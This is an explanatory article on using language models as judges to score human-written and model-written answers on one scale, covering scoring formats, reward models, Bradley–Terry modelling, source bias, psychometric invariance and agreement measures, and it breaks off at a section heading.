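# Scoring human-written and model-written answers on one scale with LLM judges

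## How a language model is used to score answers

A judge model is a language model that scores or compares answers to a question. Researchers call this practice LLM-as-a-judge, where LLM stands for large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. A developer writes a prompt containing an instruction, the question and one or more answers, sends it to the model, and reads a number or a choice from the reply. The answers may come from students, doctors or lawyers, or from other language models. Some projects put human and model answers on one scale, which is useful only if the judge treats both alike.

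*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the method and was the first to test it systematically. Chatbots had begun to write long, open-ended answers that no answer key covers, and the older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, worked badly on them. Human rating was slow and expensive, so the researchers used strong models, chiefly OpenAI's GPT-4, as judges instead. They did not claim the idea was new, since they had tried it in an earlier blog post and cited ten other works that did something similar. They compared the models' judgments with people's on two collections. MT-bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions on subjects from creative writing to maths. Chatbot Arena is a website where users put one question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply. Excluding ties, GPT-4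 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

### One question, two answers

Here are two invented answers to the question "Why does ice float on water?" A physics teacher writes, "Water expands by about nine per cent when it freezes. Ice is therefore less dense than the water around it, and floats." A chatbot writes four paragraphs under a bold heading. It explains that freezing locks the molecules into an open lattice, which makes ice less dense than the liquid, and adds that lakes freeze from the top down. But it wrongly names trapped air bubbles as the second main cause.

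The *source* of an answer is whether a person or a language model wrote it. The teacher's answer and the chatbot's form a *cross-source pair*. Answers from two teachers would form a *same-source pair*, and so would answers from two different chatbots. Zheng and colleagues gave their judges only chatbot answers, so their study tested only same-source pairs and does not show whether the result holds for cross-source pairs.

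The field's terms also tend to separate model-written from human-written text. The checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) distinguishes "LLM-as-evaluator", a model that assesses model-written text, from "LLM-as-annotator", a model that labels text no model wrote. A judge scoring answers to the ice question has to do both jobs on one scale.

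### The scoring formats

| Format | What the judge receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scoring | The question and one answer | A number: say 6 for the teacher and, in a separate call, 8 for the chatbot |
| Pairwise comparison | The question and both answers, marked A and B | A, B or a tie |
| Scoring against a reference | The question, one or both answers, and an answer to measure them by | A number or a choice |
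| Scoring against a rubric | The question, one answer and a list of criteria | A verdict on each criterion, which a program turns into points |

**Pointwise scoring.** The template published by Zheng and colleagues tells the model to act as an impartial judge and consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. It asks for a short explanation, then a rating from 1 to 10 inside double square brackets, so that a program can find it. Most pointwise judges use a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, according to *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a study of judges in software engineering. *Taming Variability* (2025) uses a scale of 0 to 100, with 60% of the weight on correctness. Its judge receives only the first sentence or the final-answer line of each answer, cut to 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), which reduces the effect of style and length. On the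 ice question, that cut would remove most of the chatbot's answer, including its mistake.

The judge scores the two answers in separate calls, and nothing carries over from the first call to the second. A 6 for the teacher and an 8 for the chatbot are comparable only if the judge uses the scale in the same way for both kinds of text. Whole-number scores also lose detail through rounding. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) describes a remedy called G-Eval, which averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. If a judge on a five-point scale assigns probability 0.2 to a 3, 0.7 to a 4 and 0.1 to a 5, the answer gets 3.9 instead of the most likely score, 4.

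In **pairwise comparison**, the judge sees both answers in one prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. An answer's *win rate* is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Many judges favor the answer in a particular position, so Zheng and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. This doubles the number of comparisons, which already grows quickly because ten answers to one question make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. The method also needs a second answer, and RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* points out that in some open-ended work there isn't one.

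Pointwise scores are easy to convert into comparisons. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) checks which of two scores is higher. A single comparison isn't enough to recover the scores, because the chatbot's answer can win over the teacher's even when both are poor.

**Scoring against a reference.** Zheng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 misgraded elementary maths problems it could solve when asked directly, because the wrong answers in the prompt misled it. They measured this on ten maths questions, showing GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgments. This fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had written beforehand without seeing the two answers.

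The reference in that test was model-written, but *SurveyEval* (Zhao et al., 2025) uses a human-written one. Its judge receives a published-style academic survey written by people as a reference while it scores a generated survey on the same topic. The human text is never scored, so a benchmark built this way gives no direct evidence of how its judge would score human writing. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) provides such evidence because its judge scores students' own solutions against a reference answer and must decide on partial credit when steps are missing.

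**Scoring against a rubric.** A rubric splits the mark into parts. For the ice question, it might award 4 points for saying that ice is less dense than liquid water, 4 for explaining the lattice and 2 for saying roughly how much water expands, and deduct 3 for blaming trapped air. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and a program adds up the points. The teacher gets 4 + 2 = 6 points out of 10, and the chatbot gets 4 + 4 − 3 = 5. The same judge could therefore put the chatbot ahead by 8 to 6 under pointwise scoring and behind by 5 to 6 under the rubric, because the rubric deducts 3 points for the mistake.

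In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, one model turns physicians' answers into criteria with positive or negative weights, and another checks the answer being scored against each criterion. The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which draws on Brazilian university entrance exams, every criterion counts equally and the judge must cite a passage of the answer to support each verdict. Some rubrics allow a third verdict for insufficient evidence. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) includes this option, with a note to use it rarely.

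According to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), rubrics are attractive because the judge makes a series of yes-or-no decisions and doesn't have to compare answers directly or calibrate a numerical score. Someone still has to choose what earns points. For a Polish legal exam, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had GPT-4o give up to 30 points for applying the right laws, up to 30 for connecting the facts into a chain of reasoning, and 1 for a consistent style.

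In this literature, "rubric" can also mean a list of described score levels from which the judge picks one, which is a form of pointwise scoring. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a multiple-choice question.

### Prompted judges, fine-tuned judges and reward models

A *prompted judge* is a general-purpose model that scores answers from instructions alone, with no training for the task. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, uses two prompted judges and gives both the rubric in the prompt.

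A *fine-tuned judge* is a language model trained further on examples of scoring. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna-13B, a small open chatbot, on the votes of Chatbot Arena users. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) trained a grader for *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, to compare deliverables the way experts in the relevant professions do. The examples can also come from other models. Wang and colleagues describe two fine-tuned judges, PandaLM and InstructScore, whose training data came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Such a judge learns to imitate another model's verdicts and may also pick up that model's biases.

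A *reward model* scores each answer with a single number, without giving reasons or picking a letter. Developers usually build one by taking a language model and replacing the part that predicts the next token with a part that outputs the number. They train it on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one, so that better answers tend to get higher scores. For the ice question, it might return 1.3 for the teacher's answer and 2.1 for the chatbot's. With the usual training method, the scale has no maximum or minimum, and only the difference between two scores is meaningful. Developers then use the scores to train another model to write answers that score well.

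These categories overlap, because prompted judges can also supply the training signal. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses rubric verdicts on research plans in this way. Roitman also reports tests of a judge called JEV, which returns probabilities for A, B and a tie in one pass, with no explanation. On RewardBench, a collection of ordinary preference pairs, JEV was right 92.2% of the time and GPT-6 93.5%, and JEV cost 0.36% as much. On JudgeBench, where the task is to spot the correct solution to a hard problem, JEV was right 78.6% of the time and GPT-6 93.1%. A developer can combine the two by sending GPT-6 only the cases where JEV's top probability is below 0.9. This sent 34% of items to GPT-6 and kept 99% of GPT-6's accuracy at 57% of the fee.

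Wang and colleagues also count an older technique among the judges, in which an answer's score is the probability that a language model would generate it. This relies on the assumption that models are more likely to generate good text than bad text. The assumption is awkward when human-written and model-written answers are scored together, because it rewards text for resembling what a model would write.

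### Human labels

A human label is a score, choice or verdict that a person gives an answer. Many fine-tuned judges and reward models are trained on these labels, and judges of any kind are usually checked against them. The people who give the labels differ a good deal.

Crowd workers take small paid tasks through online platforms. Roitman warns that their preferences, cultural background and knowledge may not match those of the eventual users. Users can also judge answers. Zheng and colleagues sampled 3,000 Chatbot Arena votes from 2,114 IP addresses, in which voters judged answers to their own questions.

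An LLM judge that matches expert labels has matched a particular group's idea of a good answer, and who counts as an expert varies between studies. The 58 expert labellers for MT-bench were mostly graduate students. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan and colleagues hired people from the occupation in question, who ranked unlabelled pieces of work and spent over an hour on each comparison. *The LALA Benchmark* drew its six assessors from the people who had written its ideal answers. They scored 17 models on 236 questions, for a total of 4,012 scores. Where a literary question allowed several reasonable readings, they marked an answer on whether it covered the points the question's author considered necessary.

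A single label also often combines several opinions. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect the norms of research integrity, uses the majority view of three annotators as the human view. In *LLJ Cards*, a set of documentation guidelines for judges, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) object that data-labelling projects often don't report who the annotators were. They cite work in which annotators familiar with gang-related activity disagreed strongly with annotators who were not.

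### Where judges are at work now

Papers on text generation now use judge models more often than human evaluation. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers from four conferences. Fewer than 1% used a judge model before 2023. In 2025, 46% did, and the share using human evaluation had fallen from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked a judge against human ratings. Language models extracted these figures, but they matched human readers on whether a paper used a judge in 95% of 110 cases, so the trend is probably sound. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) found a similar pattern in 67 papers on estimating a model's uncertainty, where 26 relied on a judge model to decide which answers were correct and 6 used human labels.

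Benchmark builders now use LLM judges on a large scale. *SciIntBench* had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each judge 21,600 responses, though Claude returned a usable verdict on only 95.5% of them. *GIM* (2026) sends every response to five judges from three companies. Among commercial platforms, Microsoft offers graders that label or score a model's output. OpenAI has offered graders for testing and training that compare an answer with a reference and return a number from 0 to 1, but it is now phasing them out. Chehbouni and colleagues also report uses in summarisation, safety work, data labelling and the social sciences.

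In most of these projects, the judge scores only model-written answers, but in *GDPval* a professional and several models do the same task, so its comparisons include human-written answers paired with model-written ones. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues have made their automated grader publicly available for 220 of these tasks, but still recommend that human experts do the grading.

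## Why put human and model answers on one scale, and what that assumes

A shared scale has two main uses. It lets a benchmark such as *GDPval* measure whether a model's work matches a professional's. It also lets a developer train one reward model on preference data that includes both human and model answers, for instance by mixing pairs of chatbot replies with pairs of one human answer and one chatbot reply.

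Both uses need a judge that can compare human answers with model answers, not just rank chatbots well. The claim that a model has caught up with lawyers depends on the gap between their scores. A judge can correctly rank lawyers against other lawyers and models against other models and still get that gap wrong.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each competitor i a quality score q_i and assumes that

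P(i beats j) = σ(q_i − q_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each side a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. In the ice example, the reward model returned 1.3 for the teacher and 2.1 for the chatbot, so under this formula the chatbot would win 69% of the time. The competitors can be single answers, but in a benchmark they are usually whole systems or groups of professionals, each with one score based on comparisons across many questions.

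Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed the model in 1952. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, traces it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo. Hunter writes it with positive strengths, P(i beats j) = γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j), which is the same formula with q equal to the logarithm of γ. Chess Elo ratings also follow this formula in different units, with one unit of q equal to about 174 Elo points. Judges often declare ties, and Hunter describes several extensions that allow for them. In Davidson's 1970 extension, the probabilities of a win, loss and tie are in the ratio γ_i : γ_j : θ√(γ_iγ_j), so ties are most common between answers of equal strength, and θ sets how common they are.

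An analyst estimates the scores by finding the values that make the observed wins and losses most probable. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing, and the analyst has to fix the zero by convention. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, make the scores sum to zero. This is harmless, since nobody needs to know how good an answer is in absolute terms. A second free constant appears when the competitors fall into two groups that are never compared with each other, and it is a serious problem because it leaves the gap between the groups undetermined.

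### Why the two groups have to meet

Suppose a lawyer, Ana, beats another lawyer, Ben, 73% of the time, and model M beats model N 73% of the time, but nobody has compared a lawyer with a model. The scores Ana 1, Ben 0, M 1, N 0 fit these results perfectly. If the lawyers' scores stay the same, M 11 and N 10 fit just as well, but make both models far better than both lawyers. M −9 and N −10 also fit just as well, and make both models far worse.

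Statisticians describe this with a *comparison graph*, in which each competitor is a dot and a line joins any two that someone has compared. The graph is connected if a path of lines leads from each dot to every other. Hunter credits L. R. Ford with the point, made in 1957, that when two groups have no comparisons between them, there is no basis for rating a member of one against a member of the other. Bong and Rinaldo add that no amount of data will settle the ranking across the groups. For example, more contests between chatbots would not help rank Ana against M.

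A connected graph doesn't always guarantee finite scores. If the models win every comparison with the lawyers, raising all the models' scores always improves the fit, so the estimated gap grows without limit. Ford's condition rules this out by requiring that, however the competitors are divided into two sets, each set has at least one win over the other. When the condition fails, the estimated chance of a win can be 0 or 1, as Butler and Whelan explain in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. In a small test, a judge with a strong bias toward model-written text could easily pick the models every time.

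The number of cross-source pairs also limits how precisely the gap can be estimated. In Bong and Rinaldo's analysis, a comparison is most informative when the two sides are evenly matched. Its weight is p(1 − p), where p is one side's chance of winning, so it falls from 0.25 when the scores are equal to about 0.02 when they are 4 apart. With 100 cross-source comparisons and a roughly even split, the standard error of the gap is at least 0.2, so the true win rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 60%. Adding thousands of pairs of chatbot answers would barely narrow that range.

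Pointwise judges and reward models make this easy to overlook because they return a number for any text. A reward model trained only on pairs of chatbot replies will still score a lawyer's letter, even though its training data included no comparisons between lawyers' letters and chatbots' letters. The gap between their scores therefore depends on how the model generalizes from chatbot text to lawyers' writing.

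### Adding a term for the source

Cross-source comparisons connect the graph, but if a judge makes them, the judge's own lean goes into the gap. One extra term is enough to represent this. Let s be 1 for a model-written answer and 0 for a human-written one, and let q be the scores that fit the choices of human raters. The judge then follows

P(judge picks i over j) = σ(q_i − q_j + b(s_i − s_j)).

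The number b is the judge's source bias. In a same-source pair, s_i and s_j are equal, so b cancels and the judge chooses as the human raters would. In a cross-source pair, the judge adds b to the model-written answer's lead. With b = 1, the effect is as follows.

| People pick the model's answer | The judge picks it | Error in the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 50% | 23 points |
| 50% | 73% | 23 points |
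| 73% | 88% | 15 points |
| 88% | 95% | 7 points |

The error is largest when the contest is close, which is when people want to know whether a model has reached professional level. A model that loses to professionals almost three times out of four appears to be their equal. The error also affects rankings of single answers, because a human-written answer ranks below a model-written one whenever its real lead is smaller than b.

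Because q comes from human raters, the definition counts only the judge's departure from them. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) applies the same standard to other cues. The researchers added four short markers to answers whose text was otherwise identical, including a bandwagon marker, which appeals to what other people think. If competent people had also marked those answers down, the judge's lower scores could have been a reasonable use of evidence. But people's ratings changed by no more than 0.30 points, while the judge's fell by 1.56 for the bandwagon marker and by between 0.57 and 0.94 for the other three, so the researchers attributed the drop to the judge. This standard misses errors that the judge shares with human raters. If the raters are too easily impressed by long, tidy chatbot answers, their mistake goes into q, and a judge that copies it has a b of zero.

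A source term resembles the home-field advantage in sport. Hunter gives a version of the model, from Agresti, in which the home team's strength is multiplied by a constant. Taking logarithms turns that constant into an added term like b. The home advantage can be estimated from results because teams play both at home and away. Similarly, a tester can measure a judge's lean toward the first or second position by swapping the two answers. But the effect of source can't be measured this way, because the same answer can't be human-written in one comparison and model-written in another.

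For this reason, the judge's verdicts alone can't reveal b. Add any number δ to the score of every model-written answer and subtract δ from b, and the two changes cancel in every pair:

(q_i + δs_i) − (q_j + δs_j) + (b − δ)(s_i − s_j) = q_i − q_j + b(s_i − s_j).

A judge gives the same verdicts whether models are truly better by 1 and the judge is unbiased, or models are no better and the judge's bias term b is 1. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove this for any fixed property of an answer and then check it on real judges. They tested elaborate wording, which they could add to an answer without changing its content. In 48 sets of verdicts, they changed the bias term and refitted the quality scores, and the fit did not change at all, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

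Software will still return a value for b if the analyst supplies a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data about which values are plausible. Xu and colleagues show that the usual prior in effect assumes quality is unrelated to the property in question, so apparent quality that varies with the property is treated largely as bias. In their cautionary example, people did rate longer machine-written summaries higher, and correcting for length cut the share of the best summaries that the method found from 52% to 43%. If the property is the answer's source, the prior assumes that people and models write equally good answers on average. The benchmark is meant to test whether they do, so the correction would tend to remove any real difference along with the bias.

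Replacing the free quality scores with a formula doesn't help. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, under *Bradley–Terry model*, describes a version by A. Springall in which the logarithm of each competitor's strength is a weighted sum of measured variables. Source (human or model) could be one of these variables, with a weight estimated from the data. But that weight would combine the judge's bias toward model-written answers with any real advantage they have that the other variables don't capture.

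Separating a difference in quality from the judge's lean toward one source, b, requires evidence beyond the judge's verdicts. Xu and colleagues isolated the lean toward elaborate wording by writing each answer in a terse and an elaborate version, so that the versions matched in quality and any preference between them reflected the wording. A similar test for source would need a person and a model to express the same content equally well, and someone would have to verify that they had. A more general method is to collect human labels on pairs of one human and one model answer, then estimate b from the difference between people's choices and the judge's.

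Reward models can also be biased by an answer's source. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), five of the nine tests in CALM, a catalogue of judge biases, don't apply to reward models. Those tests change the order of the answers or refer to them by label, whereas a reward model typically scores each answer separately. But source is a property of the answer, so it can affect the score even when the judge sees only one answer.

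### How 77% agreement can hide a 23-point error

Researchers usually validate a judge by how often it agrees with people, and a mixed test set makes that figure very forgiving. Suppose a test has 10,000 pairs, of which 9,000 are same-source and 1,000 are cross-source. The judge agrees with people on 80% of the same-source pairs. On the cross-source pairs, the two answers are equally good in people's eyes, so people split 50–50. The judge has b = 1 and picks the model's answer 73% of the time, independently of which answer the human rater chose. The cross-source pairs then divide like this:

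| | Judge picks the model's answer | Judge picks the person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rater picks the model's answer | 365 | 135 |
| Rater picks the person's answer | 365 | 135 |

The judge and the rater agree on 365 + 135 = 500 of the 1,000 pairs, so overall agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 77%. That is only 3 points below the judge's 80% on same-source pairs, and a developer could reasonably accept it. But the judge prefers the model's answer to the person's 73% of the time, when the correct figure is 50%.

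The 77% agreement rate can't be used to estimate b here, because it would be the same if b were 3, with the judge picking the model's answer 95% of the time, or 0, with the judge giving the correct win rate. Whenever people split evenly on a set of pairs and the judge chooses independently of them, agreement on those pairs is 50%, however strongly the judge favors one side.

The example also works if the judge's choices aren't independent of the raters'. Suppose the judge picks the model's answer every time the raters do, which is as closely as it can match them with a 73% win rate. It then agrees with them on 77% of the cross-source pairs and 79.7% of the whole set, but the error is still 23 points. To catch the error, a developer has to report the cross-source pairs separately and compare the judge's win rate on them with the raters'.

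*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) concludes from data on summaries that people and LLM judges can agree about which summaries are good and still differ over which cases are hard to judge. When they differ in this way, an overall agreement figure may overstate the judge's reliability. Features of the text and of the system that wrote it predicted some of the cases that people found easy and LLMs found hard.

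### The same problem in educational testing

Exam designers have worked on this problem for decades. Suppose a maths question relies on the rules of cricket, and pupils who follow cricket do better on it than equally able pupils who don't. Psychometricians, who study the theory of testing, call this *differential item functioning*, which means that equally able people from different groups have different chances of success on the same item. Holland and Wainer's book *Differential Item Functioning* is a standard reference. A wider requirement, *measurement invariance*, is that a test relates to the ability it measures in the same way in every group. William Meredith's 1993 paper on factorial invariance is a classic statement of it.

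With an LLM judge, the writers correspond to the pupils, and the judge, or a single criterion in its rubric, corresponds to the exam question. The two groups are people and models. A nonzero b is then differential item functioning, because two answers of equal quality have different chances of a good score depending on whether a person or a model wrote them. Xu and colleagues cite both works and concede that their impossibility result would not surprise a psychometrician.

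Invariance comes in degrees. *Position* (2025), a paper that opposes giving AI systems tests designed for people, treats an observed score as the sum of a starting level, the true trait multiplied by a factor called the loading, and noise. Strong invariance requires the starting level, loading and noise to match between groups. Metric invariance, a weaker form, requires only equal loadings. A judge with a constant b meets the weaker standard, because an improvement counts for as much in a lawyer's letter as in a chatbot's, although the chatbot starts from a higher level. Its scores can be used to compare lawyers with each other or chatbots with each other, but not lawyers with chatbots. If the judge also gives less credit for extra accuracy in human-written text, the loadings differ too, and no single value of b can describe the bias.

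A method called many-facet Rasch measurement, which John Michael Linacre set out in 1989, separates the contributions of raters, questions and the things they rate. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used it to compare nine LLMs with human raters on social media comments, which each rater scored on ten questions about hatefulness. Their model is

log odds of the higher of two neighbouring ratings = θ − δ − α − τ,

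where θ is the comment's hatefulness, δ the difficulty of the question, α the rater's severity and τ the threshold for that step on the rating scale. A rater with high severity needs more before calling something hateful. All nine LLMs were less severe than the median person, so they flagged comments more readily.

A constant difference in severity wouldn't affect a comparison of two answers, since it applies to both. It becomes a problem when severity depends on what the judge is rating. Sachdeva and Boudol tested for this by adding a term for the group that a comment targeted, and 82 of the 126 terms they estimated were statistically significant. For example, all nine LLMs had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims than their general severity predicted. A term for whether a person or a model wrote the text would have the same form, but it can't be estimated from their data because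 people wrote every comment.

The study also found that a scale built from the LLMs' ratings alone put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.916, but the two scales diverged at the severe end, on questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. On the violence question, the LLMs agreed well with each other even though they used the five response options out of order. A good ranking and agreement among judges therefore can't establish that the scale works, let alone that it works equally well for human and model authors.

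The analogy is weak when bias affects every criterion. To find an unfair exam question, psychometricians first match pupils on ability, often by total test score. If every question favored the same group, the totals would be unfair too, and matching on them would hide the bias. A rubric is vulnerable to this because a judge's overall impression of an answer can influence its verdict on every criterion. Exam researchers call this a halo effect, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audits LLM essay scoring for it and for severity. Judges therefore need to be checked against something outside the rubric.

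Few studies have checked invariance across sources, though some report the omission. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) measures LLMs' test answers against scales calibrated on people, and its reporting checklist lists invariance between the two sources as "not established".

### Whether one number exists at all

Using one scale assumes that quality is a single quantity, which a judge may measure well or badly. A serious objection is that answers differ in accuracy, depth, tone and much else, and people weigh these differently. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) point out that when two options differ in many ways at once, a choice between them doesn't reveal which difference decided it. This problem is acute for cross-source pairs. The teacher's answer about ice and the chatbot's, for example, differ in length,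 layout, detail and correctness. Wojtowicz and colleagues also cite researchers who argue that a single reward function can't represent the variety of human preferences.

Preferences may not even form an order. Suppose a physics student also answers the ice question, and the three answers rank as follows:

| | Accuracy | Depth | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Student | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
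| Chatbot | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

A rater who picks whichever answer is ahead on two of the three qualities will prefer the teacher to the student, the student to the chatbot and the chatbot to the teacher. No set of scores can reproduce this circle, because each answer would need a higher score than the next, all the way round. If each of these preferences held in 80% of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model would give all three answers the same score and predict 50% for every pair. Even when preferences don't form a circle, the model determines the third win rate from the other two. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A has to beat C 88% of the time. Analysts should check this prediction against the data.

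Statisticians have long known that one dimension may be too few. Bradley's review of the field, *Paired Comparisons*, lists multidimensional scaling, which places items in a space instead of on a line, among the areas that gave rise to interest in paired comparisons.

The best reply is that a scale can measure quality for a stated purpose, under a stated rubric, rather than quality in general. The rubric for the ice question put the teacher's answer ahead only because it penalized blaming trapped air. A teacher choosing a handout would want that penalty, but someone collecting ideas for a lesson might not. Once the weights are fixed, every answer has a total, so the ranking can't be circular. The resulting claim, that the model matches professionals on this rubric for this use, is narrower but clear.

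Wojtowicz and colleagues offer some practical support for this reply. They have an LLM name the qualities that matter in a field, then fit a separate Bradley–Terry scale to each one. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people each, limiting the model to these qualities improved its predictions of new choices. Chatbot answers were harder to describe, with fifteen named qualities covering only about 6% of the variation between answers in the researchers' numerical representation, compared with 14–17% for dilemmas, films and wines. Much of that variation may be irrelevant to anyone's preferences, but the low figure is a reason to be cautious about short rubrics.

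Sachdeva and Boudol explain that researchers in the Rasch tradition first define the quality they want to measure, then write questions to cover its range. If the data fit poorly, they treat that as information about the questions, the raters or the definition, rather than adjusting the statistical model until it fits. A benchmark builder who worked this way would find out whether a single scale was defensible before publishing a ranking on it.

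The reply works better for benchmarks than for reward models. A benchmark's designers can publish their purpose and weights, and readers who disagree can ignore the result. A general chatbot's reward model has to be trained to give one score using ratings from people who had different purposes in mind, and often nobody recorded those purposes. A clear purpose also doesn't remove source bias. If a judge more readily recognizes an explanation of the lattice in a chatbot's four paragraphs than in a teacher's equally complete sentence, the chatbot gets more points under the same criterion.

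## Measuring agreement with human labels

To check a judge, researchers have people label a sample of the answers it scored, then calculate how well the two sets of labels match. Different measures of agreement can give very different impressions of the same judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers in medicine usually use kappa or intraclass correlation for categories and ratings, Pearson or Spearman correlation for continuous scores, and win rates for pairwise comparisons.

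### Agreement on labels

*Raw agreement* is the share of answers to which the judge and a person give the same label. It suits tasks where every label is common. It ignores luck and the direction of the mistakes. Suppose a person and a judge each sort 100 answers into good and bad:

| | Judge says good | Judge says bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person says good | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Person says bad | 8 | 2 | 10 |
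| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 84 answers, which sounds respectable. But each calls 90% of the answers good, and two raters who handed out labels at random in those proportions would agree 82% of the time. They would both say good in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both say bad in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. *Cohen's kappa* subtracts this chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11.

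A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low value here reflects a real failure, because the judge identified only two of the ten answers that the person labeled bad. A judge that labeled every answer good would have matched the person's labels 90% of the time and had a kappa of 0.

Kappa is suited to measuring agreement between two raters who use unordered labels. It depends on how common each label is as well as on how well the raters agree, so kappas from different datasets aren't directly comparable. Landis and Koch proposed in 1977 that values from 0.41 to 0.60 be called moderate, from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect, but these bands are only a rule of thumb.

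Kappa calculates chance agreement from how often each rater gives each label. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, replaced kappa with Scott's pi, a closely related measure, citing theoretical problems with kappa. Scott's pi uses the average of the two raters' label rates. The two measures are equal when both raters call the same share of answers good, as in the table. When one rater is more lenient, Scott's pi is lower, which helps catch a judge that is too generous.

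*Gwet's AC1* estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, the estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of answers that the raters call good. In the example this is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so AC1 is (0.84 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.80. Researchers report AC1 when one label dominates and kappa seems too low. But AC1 can be too high. The judge that calls everything good would have an AC1 of 0.89, so AC1 is most useful alongside kappa and the table of counts.

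*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned at random. It allows for any number of raters, missing labels and numerical scales, so it suits projects in which many people each label part of the data. In the example it is 0.12. Like kappa, it falls when one label is rare. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), the doctoral students Nakamura, Tan and Yean independently labelled 100 political texts from each of 14 published studies. They agreed 90% of the time on average about whether a text concerned commercial issues, but alpha was only 0.37.

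### Agreement on scores

On a scale from 1 to 5, mistaking a 4 for a 5 is a smaller error than mistaking a 1 for a 5, but ordinary kappa treats them alike. *Weighted kappa* weights each disagreement by its size. The usual quadratic version squares the gap, so a one-point gap counts 1 and a four-point gap counts 16. This suits essay marks and other ordered ratings, but a judge can make many one-point errors and still get a high value.

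Correlation measures show only whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together. *Pearson's correlation*, r, measures how closely a plot of the judge's scores against the person's follows a straight line. It suits numerical scores with even steps. *Spearman's correlation* does the same with ranks, so it suits scales on which only the order can be trusted. *Kendall's tau* is the share of answer pairs that the judge and the person put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a tau of 0.8 means that they order 90% of pairs the same way. Kendall's tau and Spearman's correlation suit benchmarks meant only to rank systems.

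*Intraclass correlation* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the raters or noise. It fits numerical ratings by two or more raters. Papers need to report which of its two versions they use. The consistency version ignores any constant difference between raters, while the absolute-agreement version counts it as error.

The choice of agreement measure matters when the judge's scores differ from a person's by a constant amount. Suppose a person scores five answers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the judge scores each one 2 points higher, at 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8.

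| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlation | 1.00 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.56 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.50 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared gaps | 0.40 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.14 |
| Raw agreement | 0% |

All three correlations are perfect even though the judge never gives the right score. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a hypothetical judge that scores 0.3 too low on a scale from 0 to 1 could have a correlation of 0.95 with human scores but a kappa of only 0.45.

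Such an offset works like a rater's severity, and leaves the ranking intact unless the judge applies it to one source alone.

### Scores that bunch near the top

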